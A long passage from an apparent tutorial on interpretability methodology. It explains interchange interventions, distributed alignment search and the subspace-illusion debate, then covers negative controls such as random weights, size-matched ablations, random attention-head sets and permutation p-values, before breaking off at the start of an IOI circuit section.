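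After a swap, an activation that contained 5 of "spider" and 0 of "ant" contains 0 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The researcher doesn't have to choose a strength, because the swap uses the amounts already in the activation. Anthropic's spider-to-ant experiment used this kind of swap, with directions from the Jacobian lens.

An interchange intervention, like activation patching, replaces part of a network's run on one input with the corresponding part of a run on another. But the researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be using, and predicts the result of every exchange from it. The underlying theory, causal abstraction, describes when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability and notes that researchers have also used it to study weather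 patterns and human brains.

Take a task that researchers often use to test the method. The input is four items, and the network has to say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. So A, A, B, B gives "true", and so does A, B, C, D. One possible algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two results. The test has four steps:

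1. Write the algorithm as a causal model, with a variable for each intermediate result.
2. Choose a part of the network that might hold one of them, such as the result for the left pair.
3. Run the network on a base input, but replace that part with its value from a source input.
4. Make the same replacement in the causal model and compare the two outputs.

| Input | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Predicted output |
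|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, B | Yes | Yes | True |
| Source: A, B, C, D | No | No | True |
| Base, with the left result from the source | No | Yes | False |

Both inputs give "true" on their own, so carrying over the source's answer would also give "true". If the network answers "false" after the exchange, that is evidence that the exchanged part holds the result for the left pair.

Researchers repeat this over many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of exchanges where the network's output matches the causal model's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the causal model. In practice, researchers test only a sample of these interventions. With only two possible answers, as here, random guessing would score about 50%.

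### Learning what to exchange

A variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which may also carry other information, so exchanging whole neurons may fail even if the proposed algorithm is right. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead looks for a combination of directions to exchange. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it as a replacement for brute-force search.

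DAS learns a rotation $R$ of the activation space. After the rotation, the first $k$ numbers should hold the variable, and the rest should hold everything else. If $P$ keeps the first $k$ numbers of a vector and sets the others to zero, the exchange is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top P R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

With $k = 1$, this replaces the base activation's component along a single direction with the source's. Training leaves the network's own weights alone and adjusts only $R$, to make the network's output after each exchange match the output $y$ that the causal model predicts. It minimises

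$$L = -\sum \log p(y \mid \text{base input, exchange})$$

The researcher has to choose $k$ in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, removed this requirement by also learning how much of each rotated number to exchange, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The original study found perfect matches for two kinds of variable: whether two items are equal, and whether one word's meaning entails another's, as "dog" entails "animal". But the researchers could break the subspace for entailment down into representations of the individual words, which they couldn't do for equality. So even a perfect score doesn't establish that the network stores the variable in the form the causal model gives it.

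### The subspace illusion

A more serious problem is that DAS searches for any direction that produces the right outputs, so it may find one that works through a path the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

The spider-and-ant example from the start is a case of this. The activation is $(1, 0)$ for spiders and $(-1, 0)$ for ants, later layers respond only to the second number, and the direction is the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The spider activation has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, and the ant activation has $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Exchanging the spider's component into the ant run gives

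$$h' = (-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

This changes the output, although exchanging either number alone would not, because later layers don't use the first and the second is 0 in both runs. The diagonal carries information about the animal through the first number and affects the output through the second, but the network itself never connects the two.

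Exchanging the whole activation turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$, which has no effect on the output. If exchanging the whole activation has no effect but exchanging one direction has a large one, that direction probably isn't carrying the signal in normal runs.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small. In the John-and-Mary task, the model uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Exchanging that information should make the model choose the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this information in the activations of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They found another in the residual stream just after that layer.

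They measured how far each exchange lowered the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A fall of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer favours either name. They then removed the part of each direction that the next step doesn't use and repeated the exchange. For the MLP, they removed the part that its output matrix maps to zero, and for the residual stream, the part that the three main name-copying heads don't read.

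| What they exchanged | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The MLP direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual-stream direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

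The residual-stream direction passes both checks, since exchanging the whole stream had a similar effect and removing the ignored part made little difference. The MLP direction fails both, since exchanging the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model give the right answer and removing the ignored part eliminated most of the direction's effect.

An MLP has room for many directions like this. The layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They therefore recommend using DAS on the residual stream, which every signal at a given position must pass through.

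The same mechanism may explain why the fact-editing method ROME works at layers where causal tracing shows little effect. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction in the MLP. When they removed the ignored part of the direction, the intervention had almost no effect. An edit can therefore succeed at a layer that never stored the fact, by opening a path through that layer.

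### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and make three main objections.

The first concerns a toy network from Makelov and colleagues. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The third number seems to carry the signal, but exchanging the component along the diagonal of the first two works equally well. If $x$ is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, the base run's hidden numbers become $(3, 2, 1)$ and its output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as in the source run.

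Wu and colleagues show that the supposedly good direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, also has an ignored part. It is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which doesn't affect the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which does. When they exchange along the second part alone, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the good direction would also be an illusion.

But this result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. Exchanging the full component along a direction requires a vector of length 1, here $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. The hidden numbers then become $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, and the output is $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$. Rescaling removes the discrepancy in this case, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make it larger. The good direction now passes the test, but so does the diagonal, because the network has only one output number and removing the ignored part leaves the same direction in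 both cases. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

The second, more general objection is that the activations real inputs produce will usually vary in some ways that later layers ignore, so an accurate direction may well have an ignored part. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about geometry, and the directions as discoveries about the network's causal structure. Makelov and colleagues partly agree, noting that rotating the toy network's hidden space would make the diagonal look like the real carrier of the signal. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, and they argue that these are meaningful units because different components do different jobs.

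Finally, Wu and colleagues consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything, while their own work on Alpaca reached about 85% accuracy even on unfamiliar kinds of input. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that one component rarely determines an answer alone. If one component shifts the logit difference by almost half, three like it would be enough to change the answer.

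Wu and colleagues are right that an ignored part doesn't discredit a direction by itself, and a 4.2% success rate isn't enough to claim that the direction is where GPT-2 stores the position of a name. But the comparison with the whole MLP doesn't depend on how the direction is divided. When all of the layer's activations change together, as they do when the input changes, the layer doesn't push the model towards the other name. The layer could still contain two signals that normally cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues consider possible but unlikely. Even then, exchanging one of them would show what the layer could contribute rather than what it contributes to a normal run. Whether the result counts as a discovery or an illusion depends on which of these a researcher set out to explain.

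### Can any network match any algorithm?

DAS uses a rotation, so it assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions, but the general idea doesn't require this. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as learning an invertible map from activations to a set of subspaces, one for each variable and another for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. A non-linear map might find variables that a rotation misses because the network stores them in a more complicated way.

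Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, the test becomes meaningless. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
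- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the reason is that every input has its own activation, so the map can give each activation a label with two parts, the value of the algorithm's variable and everything else about the input. Exchanging the first parts of two labels creates a new label, which the map can translate into any activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The exchange therefore succeeds every time, but it is the map that carries out the algorithm.

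Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on a small three-layer network for the task with two pairs of items. Accuracy fell sharply at the third layer with rotations but not with non-linear maps, so the fall may not mean that the intermediate results are gone. However, the most flexible map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights. One algorithm, which copies the first item before computing the answer, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. They attribute this to a map that wasn't flexible enough, so matching an arbitrary algorithm is harder in practice than in the proof.

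They then tested a version of the John-and-Mary task on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The algorithm's variable was the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched it perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a flexible enough map scored close to 100% throughout training. The scores for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

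One response is to use only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think this is reasonable when there is independent evidence that the network stores the variable linearly. In their own results, they are inclined to trust the rotations more, but say they can't formally justify this. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task. There is also evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a rotation might miss these.

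Researchers could instead weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They tried this with probes, because a powerful enough probe can also learn a task itself, but they never agreed on how to weigh the two.

A third response is to test the map on new kinds of input. The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's accuracy was low. A map should pass this test if it has found how the model represents the order of the names, but not if it has memorised particular names.

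However, linearity and success on new inputs don't rule out the subspace illusion. The misleading MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found was linear, and they measured its effect using names, objects, places and sentence templates that DAS hadn't seen in training.

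## Negative controls: ruling out effects that any disturbance would cause

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6", but almost any large disturbance would change the model's output somehow. So researchers use controls to check that the concept itself caused the change.

A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect if the claimed explanation is right, while a positive control should show an effect and so confirm that the experiment can detect one. Biologists routinely use both. For example, a lab that tests water for a bacterium also tests sterile water and a sample to which it has added the bacterium. If the sterile water tests positive, something has contaminated the equipment. If the sample with the added bacterium tests negative, the test doesn't work, and the lab can't trust its other negative results.

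Epidemiologists often can't choose who gets a treatment, but they can check outcomes that the treatment couldn't affect. Suppose people who take a heart drug have fewer heart attacks but also fewer road accidents. The drug can't plausibly prevent road accidents, so the people who take it are probably more careful generally, which might also explain why they have fewer heart attacks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a famous negative control from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. It had tested a huge number of places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

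Different controls exclude different rival explanations. For the spider claim, they might look like this:

| Control | Example | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal size | Add a random vector as long as the spider-to-ant change | Any change this large alters the answer |
| Matched feature | Change an unrelated feature that is about as active | Changing any active feature alters the answer |
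| Random set of components | Remove the same number of randomly chosen heads | Losing this many heads does the damage |
| Another position or layer | Make the same change at a different word | The location doesn't matter |
| Unrelated task | Make the same change while the model adds two numbers | The change disrupts everything the model does |
| Shuffled labels | Train the "spider" probe on randomly assigned labels | The probe can learn any labels |
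| Untrained network | Repeat the analysis on a network with random weights | The method gives this result for any network |

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Untrained networks posed a problem for interpretability methods well before researchers applied SAEs to language models. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working backwards. In another, they trained a network on randomly assigned labels, so it had nothing to learn about the original task.

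Some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared them to edge detectors, which can outline the objects in a picture without training. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed.

One of the weaker methods calculates the map as

$$\text{map} = x \odot \nabla_x f(x)$$

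which multiplies each pixel's value by the rate at which the network's output $f$ changes with that pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how the outline of a bird stayed visible in these maps as the weights became random. A likely reason is that the picture itself is one of the two factors, so the bird shows through even when the other factor is noise. The tests set a minimum standard, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong about what the network does.

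Probes have a similar weakness, because a flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, which compare a probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on random ones (Kousar and Zia, 2026, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*). Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy, and another probe of the same kind reaches 92% when each word in the vocabulary has a random label. Most of the first probe's success could then come from memorising words.

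Random labels test the probe. Researchers can also randomize the network's weights to test how much its training contributed to the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with random weights. In the first, probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative much better than chance. But when the researchers randomized BERT's weights 100 times and trained probes on each version, the results for the trained model were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random versions at any layer.

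In the second experiment, the probes predicted parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers still contain the information, because a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech and can still be recovered after random layers. So probe accuracy on an untrained network is an estimate of what was already in the input, and the difference in accuracy between the two networks is what the trained layers add.

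The third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the internal representations of Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the model's learned token embeddings and randomised the layers after them. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did reliably better than the random ones, but this advantage was much smaller than their advantage over guessing.

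### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretability scores for SAE features separate trained networks from random ones. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge which marked tokens would activate the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers in the largest model, while the trained version had a clearer lead in the smaller models.

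They also ran a version in which each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, leaving no consistent patterns to find. Its scores were close to chance. This rules out the possibility that the score is high for every input, which would make it useless. The score is high when the activations contain regular patterns, whether or not those patterns come from training.

The random networks' features were simpler, though, which the aggregate score did not show. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models, features in later layers were still active on only one or a few tokens. A feature that is active only on the word "spider" is easy to describe, and it may come straight from the token's embedding.

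Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** Each feature has a fixed random direction, and training adjusts only when the feature is active.
- **Frozen encoder:** A fixed random projection determines what each feature responds to, and training adjusts its threshold and direction.
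- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each feature's direction starts out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The SAEs were scored on how well they reconstructed activations and how well they supported causal editing. The editing test swapped feature values between tokens such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" to see whether this changed one fact, such as the city's country, without changing others.

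| SAE | Activation variance explained (JumpReLU SAEs) | Editing score (BatchTopK SAEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also nearly matched the fully trained one on automated interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. When the researchers used the single best feature to detect a concept such as sentiment, even the version with a frozen decoder matched the fully trained one at one setting. Both scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

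Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right for the interpretability and detection scores. It is less clear for reconstruction and editing, because the best-performing baseline, the soft-frozen SAE, isn't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in a direction set by training, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Training can therefore still change a soft-frozen feature substantially. The fully frozen SAEs did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing, so those two metrics do reflect some of what full training adds. But an editing score of 0.6 alone would be poor evidence that an SAE has found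 meaningful features, because random directions have also achieved it.

As a positive control in the same study, the researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and tested whether SAEs could find the features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. These SAEs had the right number of features and the right sparsity, both of which are unknown for a real model.

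### Disturbances of equal size

For interventions, the most direct negative control is a disturbance of the same size in the same place. Kousar and Zia built one for MambaVision, a family of image networks that combine attention blocks with another type called Mamba blocks. Mean ablation of a block with output $x$ and average output $\bar{x}$ is the same as adding

$$\Delta = \bar{x} - x$$

to the residual stream. Their control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. For example, $(3, -1, 0)$ might become $(0, 3, -1)$. The vector has the same length and enters at the same point, but no longer has anything to do with what the block computed. In a second control, they randomly flipped the signs, which keeps each number's magnitude in its original place.

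On 50,000 images, removing one block from the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled disturbances lowered it by almost exactly as much, with an average difference of 0.016 points (90% interval −0.044 to +0.016, where positive values mean that the real ablation lowered accuracy more). Much of a block ranking based only on the ablations would therefore reflect how fragile the network is at each point rather than how important each block is.

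Kousar and Zia then ran the test on two attention-only networks as a positive control. The real ablation lowered accuracy more than the shuffled one did, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 in Swin-T, so the method can detect a block whose content matters. The gap was smaller in MambaVision partly because ablating its blocks does so little damage overall. As a share of the damage from ablation, the effect of content on accuracy in the smallest MambaVision model was about the same as in Swin-T.

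A size-matched disturbance can also do more damage than the real one. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling caused a 10.1-point drop, compared with 1.4 points for the real ablation. Shuffling can put a large number where the network normally has a small one, which may disrupt later layers. Flipping signs at random avoids this problem but leaves about half of them unchanged, so the control still resembles the real ablation. In MambaVision the two controls gave nearly the same results, so a quirk of either one is less likely to explain the finding.

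Matching gets harder when researchers remove several blocks together. Suppose two blocks each add $(3, 0)$, for a total length of 6. If researchers shuffle the entries of each vector separately, they may get $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. Each vector still has a length of 3, but their sum now has a length of about 4.2. Using the same shuffle for both, for example to get $(0, 3)$ twice, keeps the total length at 6.

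Removing all of the smallest model's attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points. Separate shuffles lowered it by 4.2 points and shared shuffles, the better control, by 7.8, so most of the damage came from losing the blocks' content. In the four pairs of blocks with the strongest interactions, removing both blocks lowered accuracy by more than the two individual removals combined. Separate shuffles reproduced little of this extra damage, which made it look specific to the blocks' content, but shared shuffles reproduced nearly all of it in three of the four pairs.

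### Matching on the right property

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, used matched features instead of random directions. They studied small networks trained to solve physics equations. For each physical concept, such as the position of a shock wave, they found the SAE feature whose activation followed it most closely, then removed that feature. To measure how concentrated the effect was, they calculated the share of the space-time grid that contained 80% of it.

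As controls, they removed the ten features with the lowest values of

$$\left|\bar{z}_k - \bar{z}_{k^*}\right| + \left|\,\lVert d_k\rVert - \lVert d_{k^*}\rVert\,\right|$$

where $\bar{z}$ is a feature's average activation, $d$ is its direction, and $k^*$ is the chosen feature. This is meant to match the features on both activation and length. But the SAE fixes the length of every direction at 1, so the second term is always zero and the match is only on average activation.

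Average activation is a poor match for this question. A feature that equals 1 everywhere has the same average as one that equals 10 on a tenth of the grid and 0 elsewhere, but the second is far more concentrated. The networks' last step is also linear, so the effect of removing a feature at position $x$ and time $t$ is

$$\Delta u(x, t) = z_k(x, t)\,(W_{\text{out}}\, d_k)$$

The part in brackets is constant, so the map of the effect has the same shape as the map of the feature's activation, whatever the network has learned. The formula therefore guarantees the similarity that Patil and colleagues present as causal evidence.

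The control results also conflict with the paper's summary. The paper defines the advantage as the chosen feature's share of the grid minus the controls' average share, so a negative value favours the chosen feature. The value was negative for two of the six equations (−0.025 and −0.013) and positive for the other four (up to +0.125). By that definition, the controls were more concentrated than the chosen feature for four equations, yet the paper counts these positive values as successes.

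### Random sets of attention heads

With attention heads, researchers usually compare the chosen set with random sets of the same size, and the contrast is sometimes clear. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five chosen heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6%, while removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Replacing the chosen heads' outputs with their mean values (mean ablation) lowered the score by a similar amount, 36.3%, so the effect doesn't depend on setting the outputs to zero.

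The opposite happened in Geneformer, a model of gene activity. Biologists have hoped that attention in such models would reveal which genes regulate which others. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory relationships. Kendiukhov then zeroed sets of heads and measured how well the model could still predict which genes respond when another gene is suppressed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

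| Heads zeroed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

None of the drops from ablating top-ranked heads was statistically significant, but the drop from ablating random heads was significant ($p < 10^{-8}$). Without the random set, a defender of the ranking could have argued that the model has so many backups that no ablation of this size would cause a measurable drop.

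Kendiukhov also checked that the ablation had an effect at all. Zeroing the top-ranked heads changed the model's raw outputs 23 times as much as zeroing the same number of random heads, so the top-ranked heads do something, but apparently nothing that this prediction depends on. The random heads' effect was small in absolute terms, and a random set can include an important head by luck. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the ranking than for any special role of the random heads.

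Random sets should also match the chosen set's layers, as some of the controls in Huang's audit of single-head ablation did. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared its rankings with five random orderings of all the heads, removing more and more heads from the top of each. The randomly chosen sets matched the ranked ones in number but not in layer, so a ranking that favours early heads could beat this baseline because of where those heads are.

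### How many random draws are enough

A single random control can be unusually harmful or harmless, so researchers make several and count how many have an effect at least as large as the real one. If there are $N$ random draws, the permutation p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random effects at least as large as the real one}}{1 + N}$$

If the chosen heads were no different from random ones, the real effect would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $N + 1$ effects, so its chance of coming first would be $1/(N + 1)$. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the real result itself. Without it, a researcher could report a p-value of zero after only a few draws.

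With 10 random draws, $p$ can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, however large the real effect is. It takes 19 draws to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. None of Huang's 1,000 random sets of heads matched the effect of the chosen five, which gives $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.001.

Testing on more inputs doesn't make up for having few random draws, because it makes the estimate for each draw more precise without reducing the variation between draws. Kousar and Zia used 50,000 images. With one random shuffle, the first block of Swin-T seemed to have a content effect of 1.65 points, but with ten shuffles the estimate fell to 0.32. The damage from different shuffles of that block had a standard deviation of 1.32 points, so even the average of ten has a standard error of about $1.32/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.4$.

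More draws often take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can rotate a layer's activations at random, or re-randomise part of a network, without retraining. Each draw then takes about as much compute as one run of the model, or less.

A low p-value shows only that a result would be unlikely under the control used to calculate it. Patil and colleagues tested how well features matched physical concepts by shuffling each concept's map 500 times. The real matches were more than ten standard deviations above the shuffled ones. But the real maps are smooth, and shuffling their points removes that smoothness. Two unrelated smooth maps can easily correlate, for example if both increase from left to right, whereas a smooth map and a shuffled one almost never will. Comparing the features with other smooth maps would be a harder test.

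### A control for every case

In *Prune to Probe*, Qi and Jiang (2026) ran controls on each case separately, whereas researchers usually run them once to support a general claim. They wanted to know when a reasoning model that has stated an answer can safely stop thinking. They had identified 256 internal values in Qwen3-8B that seemed to keep the model going. At each decision, they briefly set those values to zero and measured the stop margin, which is the logit for stopping minus the highest logit for any other token. As controls, they then did the same with two random sets of values from the same layers.

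Let $h$ be the normal margin, $h_T$ the margin with the chosen values suppressed, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ the margins with the random sets suppressed. On maths problems, if the model wasn't already about to stop, the method stopped it only if

$$h_T - \max(h_1, h_2) \geq 6 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_i |h_i - h| \leq 0.75$$

Suppose the normal margin is −8. The chosen intervention raises it to 3, while the two random ones raise it to −7.8 and −6. The margin under the chosen intervention is at least 9 higher than under either random one, so the first condition holds. But one random intervention moved the margin by 2, so the second condition fails and the model continues. In that state the model is sensitive to disturbances in general, which makes the large effect of the chosen intervention harder to interpret.

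In 512 test runs on maths problems, the rule stopped the model early 86 times, always with a correct answer, and saved 2.6% of the reasoning computation. It also did better than a version that replaced the chosen values with a third random set. Two random draws per decision are too few for a meaningful p-value, so the support for the method comes from these results on new problems.

The controls couldn't establish what the signal means. In multiple-choice tests on a smaller model, Qi and Jiang found that the chosen intervention's advantage over the random ones was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. It scored 0.502, where 0.5 is chance, and 71 of the 190 answers accepted on that basis were wrong. The signal seems to measure whether the model has settled on an answer.

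### Choosing on one dataset and testing on another

Huang retested the five selected heads on new examples because the largest of many measured effects is partly due to luck. Even if none of 144 heads had any effect on a task, noise would put the largest measured effect about 2.6 standard deviations above zero on average. The head with that effect would almost certainly show a larger effect than one random head on the same data, but its expected effect on new data would be zero.

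*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also used separate data for selection and testing. The researchers used 13,530 short texts, which a language model had rated for how story-like they were, to select components whose activity rises on more story-like texts. They then removed these components and measured prediction errors on 394 other texts, which people had rated. If the components help the model process stories, removing them should increase errors more on texts that are more story-like.

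For 1,211 SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between damage and story-likeness was 0.84, against 0.04 for random features. For 28 attention heads in the same model, it was 0.27 against −0.06. For two heads in GPT-2, it was −0.01, so the selection procedure didn't guarantee success on the new texts. Removing the features from the larger models also hurt story completion more than removing random features did, without comparable damage on the unrelated task, the elementary science questions in OpenBookQA.

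Liu and colleagues used only ten random sets and matched them to the chosen sets only in number of features. Most SAE features are inactive on most texts, so removing random ones may barely change the activations. We would then expect a correlation near zero whether or not the chosen features are specific to stories. A stricter comparison would have used features that are equally active on another kind of text, such as legal documents.

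If there isn't enough data to split, researchers can repeat the selection in the control. They shuffle the data, find the best of the 144 heads again, and repeat this many times, then compare the original best head with these results rather than with a single random effect. Patil and colleagues did this when they tested how well features matched physical concepts, taking the best match out of all 512 features for every shuffled map. This correctly accounted for the selection, although the shuffled maps were too easy to beat.

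Another option is to correct the p-values. At a threshold of 0.05, about 7 of 144 useless heads will pass by chance, as happened with voxels in the salmon study. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. A permutation test needs at least 2,879 random draws per head to reach that threshold, so testing a few selected heads on new data is often more practical.

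### Random changes are easy to beat

A random direction of equal length is usually a weak control, because most directions in a large activation space have little effect on any particular answer. Suppose later layers use only 50 of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions to answer a question. A random vector has about 2% of its squared length in those dimensions, while a direction trained on that question could have nearly all of its squared length there. The trained direction would then affect the answer much more than the random one, even if it represented "insects" or "small numbers" instead of "spider".

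One improvement is to produce the control directions in the same way as the real direction. TCAV, a method for image networks that Kousar and Zia cite, learns a direction for a concept from example images and compares it with directions learned from random sets of images. Real activations at least vary along these control directions.

A stricter test uses a plausible rival. For "spider", that might mean swapping in another animal with eight legs, which should leave the answer at "8", or changing an equally active feature for webs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to two types of attention head that help models learn from examples in the prompt. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, while function-vector heads carry a summary of the task. Some heads score highly as both, so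 any damage from removing the top induction heads might come from losing function-vector heads. The study therefore ranks induction heads after excluding the top 2% of function-vector heads, does the reverse for function-vector heads, and compares both with random sets of heads.

Comparing against a rival set of heads can remove a difference that a random control would have shown. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared heads it had linked to reasoning with a set of heads from the base model. Under mean ablation, both sets lowered the benchmark score from about 60 to about 50. Ablating random heads might well have lowered the score less, which would have made the reasoning heads look special. The paper treats its zero-ablation results only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way, and leaves more careful replacements to future work.

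Even strong controls can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with an OR circuit in which A and B both copy the input. Either one is enough for the right output, so two researchers can have exactly the same evidence when one proposes that the circuit is just A and the other proposes that it is just B. Removing a random part as a control won't cast doubt on either proposal. To separate the proposals, the researchers need an experiment for which they predict different results. If the input is 0 and the researchers set A to 1, the network outputs 1. The B-only proposal predicts 0, so it is incomplete. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the A-only proposal.

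## Testing a whole circuit: how GPT-2 small completes a name

A circuit combines many claims about what different components do, so researchers also need to test it as a whole. They developed several such tests on the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave".

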